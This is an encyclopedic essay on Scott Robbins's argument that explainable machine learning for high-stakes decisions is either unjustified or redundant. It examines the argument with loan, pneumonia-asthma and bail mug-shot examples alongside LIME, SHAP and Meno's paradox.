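# The catch-22 of using machine learning for decisions that must be justified

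## Written rules, learned models and the demand for reasons

The catch-22 of explainable machine learning is an argument in the ethics of artificial intelligence about decisions that somebody has to justify, such as refusing a loan or keeping a person in jail. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argued that machine learning is not useful for such decisions, because a person must be able to check the machine's reasons, and a person who already knows the right reasons could write them into an ordinary program.

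Machine learning here means having a computer derive a decision procedure from past examples instead of having a programmer write one. A consideration is a fact about a case that counts for or against a decision, such as an applicant's debt. Its weight is how much it affects the decision, alone or in combination with others. Much depends on who chose the considerations and who chose the weights, as following one application through three procedures will show.

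### A loan application under three procedures

A hypothetical applicant earns £30,000 a year and pays £13,500 of it, or 45%, towards existing debts. She missed one payment in the past year, and her credit file is four years old.

The lender might use a hand-written rule, a procedure whose considerations and weights people chose and coded themselves. Suppose it has two clauses: refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income, and refuse anyone with two or more missed payments in the past year. The applicant is refused under the first clause. Staff chose both considerations and set the thresholds, which serve as weights here (repayments have no effect on the decision at 39% of income but lead to refusal at 41%). Robbins calls this "good old-fashioned AI" and notes that anyone who has the code has the reasons. The lender may keep the code secret, but it could make the reasons available by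 disclosing it.

A points score fitted to data is just as readable, though people did less of the choosing. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents a method for producing such scores. Each is a short list of conditions with points attached, plus a table that converts the total into a probability. One of its examples predicts loan default from records supplied by the credit-scoring company FICO; others predict breast cancer from a biopsy and whether a defendant will face any charge within four years. An invented score for the loan might look like this:

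| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments above 40% of income | +3 | 3 |
| A missed payment in the past year | +2 | 2 |
| Credit file younger than five years | +1 | 1 |
| Income above £40,000 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

Suppose about four in ten past borrowers with a total of 6 defaulted within two years, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above two in ten. Default within two years is the score's target, the outcome it is meant to predict. People chose the target, the cut-off and perhaps thirty facts for the fitting program to select from, and the program kept four. It also used the repayment records to work out that heavy debt should count three times as much as a young credit file, a ratio nobody at the lender chose. Still, the applicant could do the sum herself, so the score is a transparent model, one whose workings a person can read and follow in full.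 The hand-written rule is transparent in the same sense.

Now the lender trains a deep neural network on several hundred facts per applicant, from account histories to postcodes. The network estimates her chance of default at 38%, and the lender refuses her again. People chose the target and the pool of inputs, but the training procedure determined the rest, including combinations of inputs that nobody has a name for. Buijsman (2023) writes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that even the designers of such a model struggle to interpret it, because there are far too many calculations to follow, with up to a trillion parameters in the largest models, and because the individual calculations have no readily understandable meaning. The postcode may be a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one, in this case race, and no one could find that out by reading the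 network. An opaque model is a learned model, like this one, whose route from input to output no person can follow in full.

Robbins contrasts hand-written rules with opaque models, and he notes that by machine learning he means deep learning. The points score fits neither category well, because its weights are learned but people can read them.

### What the software takes over

These procedures differ in readability and in what the lender has handed to the computer. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses the second difference to distinguish three forms of automation.

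One form of automated decision-making translates an existing policy into software, as government agencies do when they automate eligibility for benefits. Humans still set the rules, and machine learning has no obvious role. But the results can be unsafe. Policies are often vague, so programmers end up settling questions that belonged to the policymakers, and facts that have no field on the form don't affect the decision. In one system for allocating state-funded carers, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

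Another form imitates past human decisions. A lender with experienced loan officers and no written policy could train a model on their approvals and refusals. The model would tend to reproduce their decisions, including their prejudices, but not necessarily based on the same considerations. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Because good essays tend to contain such vocabulary, the model may match teachers' marks fairly well without checking whether an essay makes sense.

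In the form called predictive optimization, the lender uses neither the policy nor the officers' judgment. It chooses a target, and the data determine which facts predict that target and how strongly. The points score and the neural network described above are both examples. Decision makers still have some discretion over which criteria to include, but predictive accuracy determines the weights, so most of what remains open to argument is the choice of target. A college that admitted applicants by predicted grades, for instance, would favour people who take easy classes.

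Of the three, only predictive optimization comes with its own reason for the criteria it uses, which is that each one demonstrably helps to predict the target. But predictive success does not show that a criterion is a good one to use. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. If the link between colour and speed is a coincidence in one group of runners, the rule fails on the next group. But suppose that the only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. Then the coach gets a fast team every time, but choosing by colour still looks foolish, and the method will stop working without warning when a second supplier opens.

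### Explaining and justifying

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that bureaucracies adopted reason-giving precisely because individual officials are inscrutable and prone to bias. This is their answer to the common objection that human minds are black boxes too, since machine learning in lending, hiring or admissions mostly replaces bureaucratic procedures rather than private hunches. Consistency alone does not satisfy the duty to give reasons, as the coach's perfectly consistent rule shows. When the stakes are high enough, they argue, respect for the people affected puts some burden of justification even on private firms.

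"Explanation" can mean several things, though, and the argument depends on distinguishing them. Suppose the applicant asks the lender why it refused her. The lender could describe the computation by saying that the network compared patterns in her application with patterns in the files of past defaulters. Robbins quotes a similar account of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which simulates many continuations and plays the move it visited most often. This account is accurate, but it would apply equally to any other move the program made in the game.

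The lender could instead name the considerations that influenced this particular output: repayments at 45% of income, a missed payment, and a young credit file. These can be assessed, but judging whether they support a refusal takes knowledge of lending. Robbins points out that the applicant may not know whether her debt ratio is high enough to count against her.

He thinks high-stakes decisions require a justifying explanation, one that names the considerations behind a decision so that others can judge whether they support it. People judge this by vetting, which means checking that each consideration is acceptable, or both relevant to the decision and permissible to use in it. An applicant's star sign is unacceptable because it is irrelevant, and her race is unacceptable because it is impermissible to use, even if it is predictive.

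Robbins uses a chess example to separate explanation from justification. A player makes a move because it leaves the pieces looking more balanced on the board. That reason explains the move but does not justify it, even though the move happens to be the best one available. There were good reasons for the move, but they were not the player's reasons, so nobody should take the player's advice on the next one. A lender that refuses an applicant because of her race is in the same position if she would in fact have defaulted, but it has also wronged her.

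Researchers disagree somewhat about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks it should go to the person using the model, such as a loan officer or judge, who needs it to decide whether to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. He calls this "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts instead from the person affected by the decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. An explanation that helps someone reapply can be useless for vetting the model's output, so it matters which purpose a technical tool serves.

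### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

The lender can read the considerations directly from the hand-written rule or the points score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For an opaque model, the lender needs a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced afterwards by a separate method.

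*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The user sees a short list of inputs, each with a weight for or against the output. For a photograph, the list becomes a set of highlighted patches. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and LIME's highlighted patches let a viewer see that the label rested on the background.

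SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, gives every input a number, and the numbers add up exactly:

output = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The base value is the model's average output, before one knows anything about the case. Each φ is the change in the expected output when one learns that input's value, averaged over all the orders in which one could learn the inputs. For a linear model with independent inputs, this is the input's weight times the gap between its value and its average, so we can calculate it by hand for the points score. Suppose 30% of all applicants have repayments above the 40% line, 20% have missed a payment, 40% have young files and 50% earn over £40,000. The average score is then 0.7. Debt contributes 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1, the missed payment 1.6, the young file 0.6 and income 1.0. Adding these to the average gives 6 again.

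Income contributes a point, although the applicant scored zero on that line, because the average applicant gets a point deducted for it. If we compare her with somebody who meets none of the four conditions, the contributions become 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both sets of numbers are correct. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines this family of methods by the gap between an output and a reference output, and somebody has to choose the reference. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers satisfies their three axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof assumes a rule for what counts as the model's output when only some inputs are known. That rule is still open to choice, and the choice affects the numbers.

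A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs, ideally a small one, that would have altered the result, without giving any weights. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the lender refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. (In the invented score, that rise would take the total from 6 to 1, partly by reducing repayments to 30% of income.) Several such statements can be true of one refusal. The drawback for vetting is that a counterfactual about income leaves out everything else that counted, including a postcode that stood in for race.

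These methods may not describe the opaque model accurately. Even when they do, they provide at most a list of the factors that influenced an output, and a person still has to judge whether those factors justify the decision.

### The principle of explicability

By 2019 the demand for explanations was close to a consensus. Robbins lists Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the drafters of the European Union's ethics guidelines among those who had endorsed some version of it. His main target is the version in *AI4People* (Floridi and colleagues, 2018). *AI4People* compared six sets of AI principles, from bodies including the IEEE (an engineers' association) and a committee of the British House of Lords, and counted 47 principles. Most fitted under four headings already used in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The paper added a fifth principle, explicability,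 to cover the remaining, recurring demand to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them.

The principle of explicability combines intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?". Floridi and colleagues think the other four principles depend on it. For example, people need to understand what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place to delegate a decision sensibly. For systems that make "socially significant decisions", Floridi and colleagues recommend that individuals be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes explicability as an umbrella term for a vast array of concepts. The idea already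 existed, and the paper finds the novelty in making it a principle alongside the established four.

The principle's wording does not specify what kind of explanation people should get. "How does it work?" could be answered with an account of the computation, which Robbins considers beside the point. He reads the principle as requiring considerations that a human can vet, arguing that a loan officer could not otherwise catch a refusal based on race. His reading seems right about the principle's purpose, but it is narrower than the text, because one can often establish who is responsible for a system without listing the considerations behind a particular output.

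## Robbins's argument that explanation makes the learned model redundant

Robbins agrees that some decisions require an explanation. He objects to the principle of explicability because it applies that requirement to AI systems, when in his view it should apply to decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. The catch-22 arises when a lender tries to meet that requirement.

### The child who hits and the child who dances

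Robbins uses his daughter as an example to argue that whether someone owes an explanation depends on the harm done, not on who acted. When she hits her brother, he expects her to explain why, because she has hurt someone. He wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, not how her arm moved. When she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he isn't cross with her. It would be unreasonable to make her justify everything she does, or to require that all children be "explicable".

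On this view, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether it comes from a clerk, a hand-written rule or a neural network, while a move in a game of Go needs none. Robbins worries that a blanket principle requiring explanations would push designers towards less powerful methods for tasks where nobody needs reasons. For instance, when a bank's machine learning software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. A false alarm is annoying, but Robbins thinks all that matters here is whether the software performs well compared with other methods.

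This weakens the principle less than it might seem to. Floridi and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to "socially significant decisions", and Robbins reads such qualifications as an admission that the decision is what matters. He adds that once someone specifies which decisions count, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. That seems right, but it changes how people should word the principle more than what a lender has to do.

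### The person in control

Robbins decides who should receive the explanation by asking what requiring one is meant to achieve. One possible purpose is learning from accidents, as when a self-driving car swerves into a barrier and kills its passenger. He thinks this can't be the whole purpose, because nobody would know that a wrongful loan refusal had done harm, so nobody would know to ask for an explanation. The purpose that covers both cases is keeping unacceptable considerations out of decisions, which is why he thinks the explanation should go to the model's user.

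Robbins imagines software that finds a brain tumour and produces a heat map of the parts of the scan that contributed most to the diagnosis. The map would probably be useless to the patient, but the physician, who is responsible for the diagnosis, can compare it with medical practice. Robbins grants that the patient or the loan applicant should sometimes get an explanation as well, for example to contest an error, but he counts that as a separate goal. He does not claim that his account of human control is the best one, only that it is the one people have in mind when they demand explicable AI.

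Robbins's argument depends on who receives the explanation. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can point out that the payment was somebody else's. She doesn't need to know anything about lending to do this, and she couldn't write a lending rule. The catch arises only for someone who knows enough about lending to judge the model's reasons, because Robbins thinks that expertise could replace the model.

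### The catch in numbered steps

The name comes from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* (1961). Yossarian, an American bombardier in the Second World War, wants to stop flying bombing missions. The army surgeon, Doc Daneeka, can ground an insane man only if the man asks. But asking to get out of combat proves that he is sane, so Daneeka can never ground anyone.

Robbins sees a similar catch in explainable AI, though it only loosely resembles the one in the novel. It is closer to the old complaint that a bank will lend only to people who can prove they don't need a loan. No airman can meet the novel's conditions, but a lender could meet Robbins's by running an explainable model and having a loan officer vet every output. On his argument, the lender would merely be wasting its money.

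Robbins doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A decision that could harm someone needs a justifying explanation.
2. So a learned model that makes such a decision must disclose its considerations for a person to vet.
3. To vet them, that person must already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision.
4. Anyone who knows the acceptable considerations can hard-code them, meaning write them into a hand-written rule.
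5. So a learned model that makes such a decision is either unjustified, because nobody can vet its considerations, or unneeded, because a hand-written rule could do the job.

Premise 1 is the lesson of the child who hits, with "harm" taken broadly enough to include violations of rights.

Premise 2 needs some defence, because a lender might prefer to justify a refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy. Robbins replies with the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, somebody answers that it was good to leave it there because the best heart surgeon in the world made the decision. The surgeon's reputation clearly doesn't justify the decision. But the example slightly favours Robbins's side, since the nurse already knows that sponges don't belong in patients, and a good record might count for more where nobody has independent evidence of a mistake.

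His courtroom example is fairer. A police officer tells a judge that a criminal is high-risk, and the judge asks why. If the reason is that the criminal threatened in custody to do much more harm once free, the judge may accept the label. If the reason is that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing, the judge should reject it. Robbins thinks a judge also needs to know the reasons when the label comes from an algorithm.

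For premise 3, Robbins imagines a model that paints modern art and gives an explanation for each brushstroke. Painters have no agreed list of considerations that justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanations to accept or reject the model's brushstrokes. A curious person might still enjoy the explanations, and a painter might learn from them, but they couldn't justify the brushstrokes.

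### His loan example

Robbins tests the argument on a lender whose opaque model decides loan applications. He supposes that researchers respond to justified calls for explanation by spending millions on an explainable model that is just as powerful. He thinks this is unlikely, because he takes explainability and power to conflict. Assuming it anyway strengthens the argument, since the catch would then hold even with a perfect explanation method.

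Each decision now comes with the considerations behind it. The model refuses one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark complexions. A loan officer should reject this output. The model accepts another applicant because her debts are low relative to her savings and her income is high relative to her rent, and the officer lets that decision stand. Robbins argues that the officer must have already known which considerations were acceptable to tell the good explanation from the bad one. In that case, the lender could have put debt, savings, income and rent into an ordinary program, left out height and race, and saved the millions.

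To reject the refusal, however, the officer only has to know that height and race are unacceptable reasons for it. The lender can use that knowledge to decide what to leave out of a program, but not what to put in.

To approve the acceptance, the officer has to see that the two ratios are relevant to a loan. This gives the lender something to put in a hand-written rule, but the explanation describes the ratios as "low" and "high", and a program needs numbers. Suppose one applicant owes half as much as she has saved and spends half her income on rent. Another owes as much as he has saved and spends a quarter of his income on rent. The first applicant looks better on debt and the second on rent. The officer could find both considerations acceptable and still not know which applicant is the safer borrower, or whether either should get the loan. The rule has to give an answer for each of them.

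### From "acceptable" to "should be used"

Robbins's wording makes this gap easy to miss. When he introduces the catch, he writes that a human must be able to check that the model's considerations are "acceptable", but then says that machine learning is unnecessary if we already know which ones "should be used".

Knowing that a lender may use a consideration is different from knowing that a good procedure would include it. A lender could know that savings, length of employment and time at the current address are all acceptable considerations and still wonder whether any of them is worth including once it has debt and income.

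The whole objection shouldn't rest on one phrase, because Robbins doesn't always switch from "acceptable" considerations to the ones that should be used. The abstract, for example, mentions only acceptable ones. But without the switch, the problem moves to premise 4, because writing a program that takes savings into account sensibly requires more than knowing that a lender may consider them.

### Four degrees of knowledge

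Part of the trouble is that "knowing the considerations" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much they let a person do:

| Degree of knowledge | What a loan officer who has it can do |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Tell whether a consideration is a good reason when somebody shows it to her |
| A list | Name the acceptable considerations before she sees any explanation |
| Weights | Say how much each consideration should count, alone and in combination with others |
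| The complete rule | State a procedure that settles every application, with its cut-offs and exceptions |

An officer who has the complete rule also has the other three kinds of knowledge, but she could have recognition without a list, or a list without weights.

Premise 3, the claim about vetting, seems to require only that a person can recognize acceptable considerations when she sees them, as the officer in the loan example does when she reads an explanation. Robbins assumes more than this when he writes that a requirement of explicability presupposes "a list of considerations that are acceptable". His painting example shows only that a person with no standards can't vet anything. A person could still have standards that she applies case by case and has never written down.

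Still, thorough vetting may take more than recognition. To check whether the model overlooked something important, a loan officer has to think of it herself, so she needs at least part of a list of relevant factors. She also needs some sense of amounts, such as how high a debt ratio must be to matter. But she can judge that repayments at 45% of income are too much for this applicant without knowing how debt trades off against missed payments for all applicants.

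Premise 4, the claim about hard-coding, requires the complete rule, or at least the weights and a cut-off. A programmer who had only a list of considerations could still write a rule that gives each one a point and refuses anyone with three points against them. But she would have made up the equal weights and the cut-off herself, and nothing in the officer's vetting supports them. Such a crude rule might work well enough, but that is an empirical question, which thinking about what vetting involves can't answer.

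As Robbins states it, the argument has a gap between premises 3 and 4, because vetting a decision requires less knowledge than making the model unnecessary. He could close the gap by showing either that nobody can vet a decision properly without the complete rule, or that a list is enough to build a rule that performs about as well as the learned model. He does neither in the 2019 paper, where he assumes that anyone who has the list can easily write the program.

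### Learned models for decisions that need no explanation

Robbins accepts machine learning for decisions that don't need explanations. In 2017 he and Henschke had already suggested using such algorithms where it is acceptable not to have an explanation. The 2019 paper turns this into a general policy, under which people should first work out which decisions need explanations. Those decisions can go to humans or hand-written rules, and the rest can go to learned models. Explainable AI keeps a role in research, where it might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour associated with a disease. Even then, Robbins thinks people could test the new consideration and hard-code it.

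He denies that this would leave learned models with nothing to do except play games. His main example is a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. On the figures he cites, from 2018, it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and it detected heart attacks 30 seconds faster on average. Lives depend on emergency calls, but the program has one narrow job within them. If it misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins reasons, the caller is no worse off than if the program hadn't been there, so people should judge it on its accuracy. (He says much the same of software that flags suspicious moles, because the consequence of a positive result is a biopsy.)

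I would expect an operator to behave differently once the program is there, though, and Robbins concedes the point in a footnote.

Robbins credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the worry that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the program detects one, and so miss cases they would have caught alone. A missed detection would then cause harm. Robbins also admits that it would be extremely difficult to establish that a particular algorithm carries no risk, and that somebody would have to set a standard. Whether a decision needs an explanation therefore depends partly on how people use the program's output, and this can change after the software is in place.

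### How readers first took it up

Some of the early attention was friendly. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed Robbins for his podcast, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should AI be Explainable?* covers both the catch-22 and the question of when to insist on explanations. A blogger at Oslo Metropolitan University who discovered Robbins through the podcast found his argument "quite compelling". OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* illustrates the hard-coding step with a rule that rejects a loan if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2 and otherwise accepts it. The example unintentionally shows a gap in the argument, because knowing that lenders may consider debt but not race isn't enough to set the threshold at 2 or to conclude that debt alone should decide the matter.

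The same post raises some problems for the policy of reserving learned models for low-stakes decisions. Such decisions can have later consequences that somebody should be accountable for, and people may disagree about whether a given decision needs an explanation. Refusing to use a model can also do harm, and the blogger asks whether we could accept the consequences of turning down an AI that proposed policies to mitigate global warming.

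Among philosophers, the claim that decisions are what need explaining has been more widely accepted than the catch-22 itself. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites Robbins among those who base the need for explanation on the decisions and the people who receive them. Buijsman concludes that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision. But he is more permissive than Robbins, arguing that an opaque system may support even a high-risk decision if the humans involved can explain that decision without referring to the system. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, still recommends avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is a requirement.

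In an earlier chapter, Buijsman calls the part of the argument about low-risk decisions uncontroversial but rejects the hard-coding step, the claim that a person who can evaluate an explanation could write the program. People can tell whether somebody has correctly identified a cat, and whether they did so on the right basis, but have great difficulty writing general rules for what makes something a cat. He notes that this difficulty is why people turned to machine learning.

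## Judging a reason without having listed it beforehand

Buijsman aims his remark about cats at the hard-coding step, but it also bears on premise 3, the claim about vetting. The remark suggests that a loan officer could recognize an acceptable consideration without having listed it beforehand.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Buijsman gives driving as a second example. A passenger can tell whether somebody drives well, and whether the driver braked for a good reason, yet would struggle to fully describe how to drive. Similarly, people know what their words mean but often define them poorly. Cognitive scientists have had to put a huge amount of work into finding out how vision picks out objects, because people can recognize a cat without knowing the rule for recognizing one.

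The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that we can know more than we can tell. A witness who knows a face could pick it out from a million others, but usually can't say how. The police of his day worked around this by showing the witness a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. She chose the ones that matched, and they combined them into a likeness. Polanyi pointed out that she must already have known the nose to match it, even though she couldn't have described it. She also couldn't say how she matched it.

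A loan officer who reads a list of considerations and accepts or rejects each one is in much the same position as the witness. The officer must have known something beforehand, so premise 3 is true if "know" covers tacit knowledge. But then premise 4 doesn't follow, because nobody can type tacit knowledge into a program. If "know" means having a list, premise 4 looks more plausible, but premise 3 looks false.

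Robbins gives an example of tacit knowledge. Doctors who examine moles have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but he grants that it is hard to describe what malignant moles look like. He doesn't discuss whether judges and loan officers might also recognize more than they can describe.

People may be worse at judging reasons they haven't listed beforehand than Buijsman's examples suggest. Someone checking whether a program has found a cat can look at the picture, but a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will default next year, and she rarely finds out what would have happened to the people she refused. Without that feedback, her sense of what counts as a good reason could be badly wrong. Only experiments can show how well people do at such checks.

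Buijsman also describes a mistake people can make when they recognize reasons without a list. A heat map might highlight a shovel in a photograph. The viewer thinks "shovel", because that is the concept people normally use. But the model may have used the colour, the shape, or some more complex combination, so the viewer may be approving a reason that she supplied herself.

### Meno's paradox

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a much older argument of the same form as the catch-22. After he and Socrates fail to say what virtue is, Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates the puzzle as a dilemma (80d–e). A person can't inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

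In Robbins's version, a lender must know which considerations are acceptable before it can vet a learned model, but a lender that knows this doesn't need the model.

Socrates answers with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet for a slave boy who has never studied geometry, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then sees that this gives an area of sixteen instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and is stuck. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy can see that a square built on it has an area of eight. Plato's explanation is that the boy's soul had the knowledge before birth and has recollected it.

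Readers who don't believe in recollection usually reply that the dilemma depends on knowledge being all or nothing. Aristotle said in the *Posterior Analytics* that a person can know a thing in one way and be ignorant of it in another. The philosopher Gail Fine has argued that true beliefs are enough to guide an inquiry, even if they fall short of knowledge. Polanyi thought the *Meno* showed that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could recognize a problem or look for its solution.

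These answers carry over to vetting fairly well. Before the boy found the right answer, he could already test for it by checking whether the area was eight. Similarly, a loan officer knows that a good reason must bear on whether the applicant can and will repay, and must be legal to use. She can apply this test to a reason she has never thought about before.

Her test is much vaguer than the boy's. He could check his answer by counting triangles, while two loan officers might disagree about whether changing jobs often bears on repayment. But the boy can state his answer once he has recognized the diagonal, and Robbins could say that a loan officer can likewise add a new consideration to a program once she has recognized it. So the standard answers to Meno show that people can vet reasons without a list, but not that they still need the learned model afterwards. That depends on what people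 can do with an unlisted consideration once they have seen it.

### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

Sometimes people see that it is wrong. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described what happened. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

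The project also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Asthmatics are actually at much higher risk from pneumonia if they stay out of hospital. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract on the case, notes that asthmatics have less risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively, a condition missing from the rule. A hospital that followed the model might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

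Caruana and colleagues say the asthma rule was discovered because it was readable. The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and the project's researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about other patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but somebody could correct it by changing the asthma weight from negative to positive.

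People could see that the rule was wrong without a list of acceptable considerations. Such a list wouldn't have helped, because asthma is clearly relevant to pneumonia and would have been on it. The mistake was to treat asthma as lowering the risk. A person had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to see the mistake, and also had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to understand why the model had made it.

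Doctors who knew this about asthma could have written it into a program, as Robbins might reply. But each patient's record in one of the project's datasets contained 46 facts, and being able to spot an error about one of them doesn't give doctors a rule for combining them all.

Relying on recognition can leave some patterns unnoticed, as a later study showed. Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to those records, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model is learned but transparent. It has a separate graph for each input and for ten pairs of inputs, and it adds up the values from these graphs. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of logistic regression, 0.857 against 0.843. It found the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. The 1990s project hadn't noticed either of these two patterns.

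Doctors presumably already knew that lung disease makes pneumonia more dangerous, but that knowledge was no use until somebody showed them the right graph. Even then, Caruana and colleagues only suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, and thought this needed investigating before anyone edited the model.

### Reasons that look right afterwards

The same model contains considerations that people can accept when they see them. For example, it treats a high level of urea nitrogen in the blood as dangerous. A doctor could have listed this consideration in advance, because levels above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut.

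The graph that combines age and cancer is a better test. The risk of dying rises with age among patients without cancer, as one would expect, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest and lower for those who develop cancer later. Few people would have thought to list this pattern, but Caruana and colleagues have a likely explanation. The youngest patients in the data were 18, so those with cancer had probably had it since childhood, and childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

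People are good at thinking of explanations, so it is easy to accept too much. In the graph for age, the risk jumps a little at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact of the model. These are reasonable guesses, but people could probably have thought of equally reasonable ones for jumps at 62 and 81.

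Even a correct explanation can be a reason to reject a consideration. Suppose somebody had defended the asthma rule by saying that asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and get help sooner. That might be true, and it would explain why they die less often. But their low risk would then depend on getting that help, so the hospital shouldn't use the low risk as a reason to send them home.

When people recognize a new consideration as a good one, such as the combination of age and cancer, Robbins could reply that a programmer can add it to a hand-written rule and the hospital can stop using the learned model. He makes this reply about a harder case, in which nobody can tell at first whether the consideration is good.

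### Robbins's eye-colour example

In the harder case, a diagnostic model associates eye colour with a disease. A physician who reads the model's explanation can't immediately say whether eye colour is an acceptable reason, so Robbins infers that the explanation doesn't justify the diagnosis. He would hard-code eye colour as a factor only if research showed that its link to the disease was strong enough to matter medically.

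Robbins seems right about the patient waiting for the diagnosis. Until someone does the research, the physician has no grounds for accepting or rejecting eye colour as a reason, and telling her that the model used it doesn't help.

Robbins's test is too weak, because the asthma rule would pass it. If researchers had checked the rule on new patients from the same hospitals, they would have found that asthmatics died less often, because the hospitals would still have been sending them to intensive care. By his standard, the researchers could then have hard-coded the rule. They would also have needed to find out why asthma predicted survival, or at least whether it would still do so once hospitals acted on the prediction. This matters less for the eye colour, because diagnosing a disease doesn't change whether the patient already has it.

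### Mug shots and the judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, carried out something close to Robbins's procedure on a decision that does need justifying. Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again if released. The researchers used records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. Judges there jailed about 23% of defendants. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision, rather than the defendant's behavior, from only the pixels of the mug shot.

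The network's AUC was 0.625, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780, so the face alone accounted for about 45% of the improvement over guessing. On another common measure, the share was 27%. The quarter of defendants the network rated most likely to be jailed, based on their faces, were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent crimes and those arrested for nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

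Most of what the network had picked up was new to people, even tacitly. Ludwig and Mullainathan adjusted for age, gender, race and skin tone, and for how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked to raters. They also wanted to adjust for what people know tacitly, so they showed participants pairs of mug shots and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had jailed. Participants did modestly better than chance. After all these adjustments, the link between the network's prediction and the judge's decision was only slightly weaker (the coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.62).

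To find out which facial features the network was using, the researchers had software alter synthetic faces to produce pairs that were as alike as possible except in the network's predicted risk of jail. Participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk and got feedback. Their accuracy started modestly above chance and rose to nearly 70%. They then described the difference, and many (over 30%, according to Bocconi University) said one face looked better groomed. The researchers repeated the exercise with pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavy or puffy face.

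Participants might have seen features in the pictures that weren't there. So Ludwig and Mullainathan had a separate group rate mug shots for each feature, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. This helps avoid the problem of a person approving her own label.

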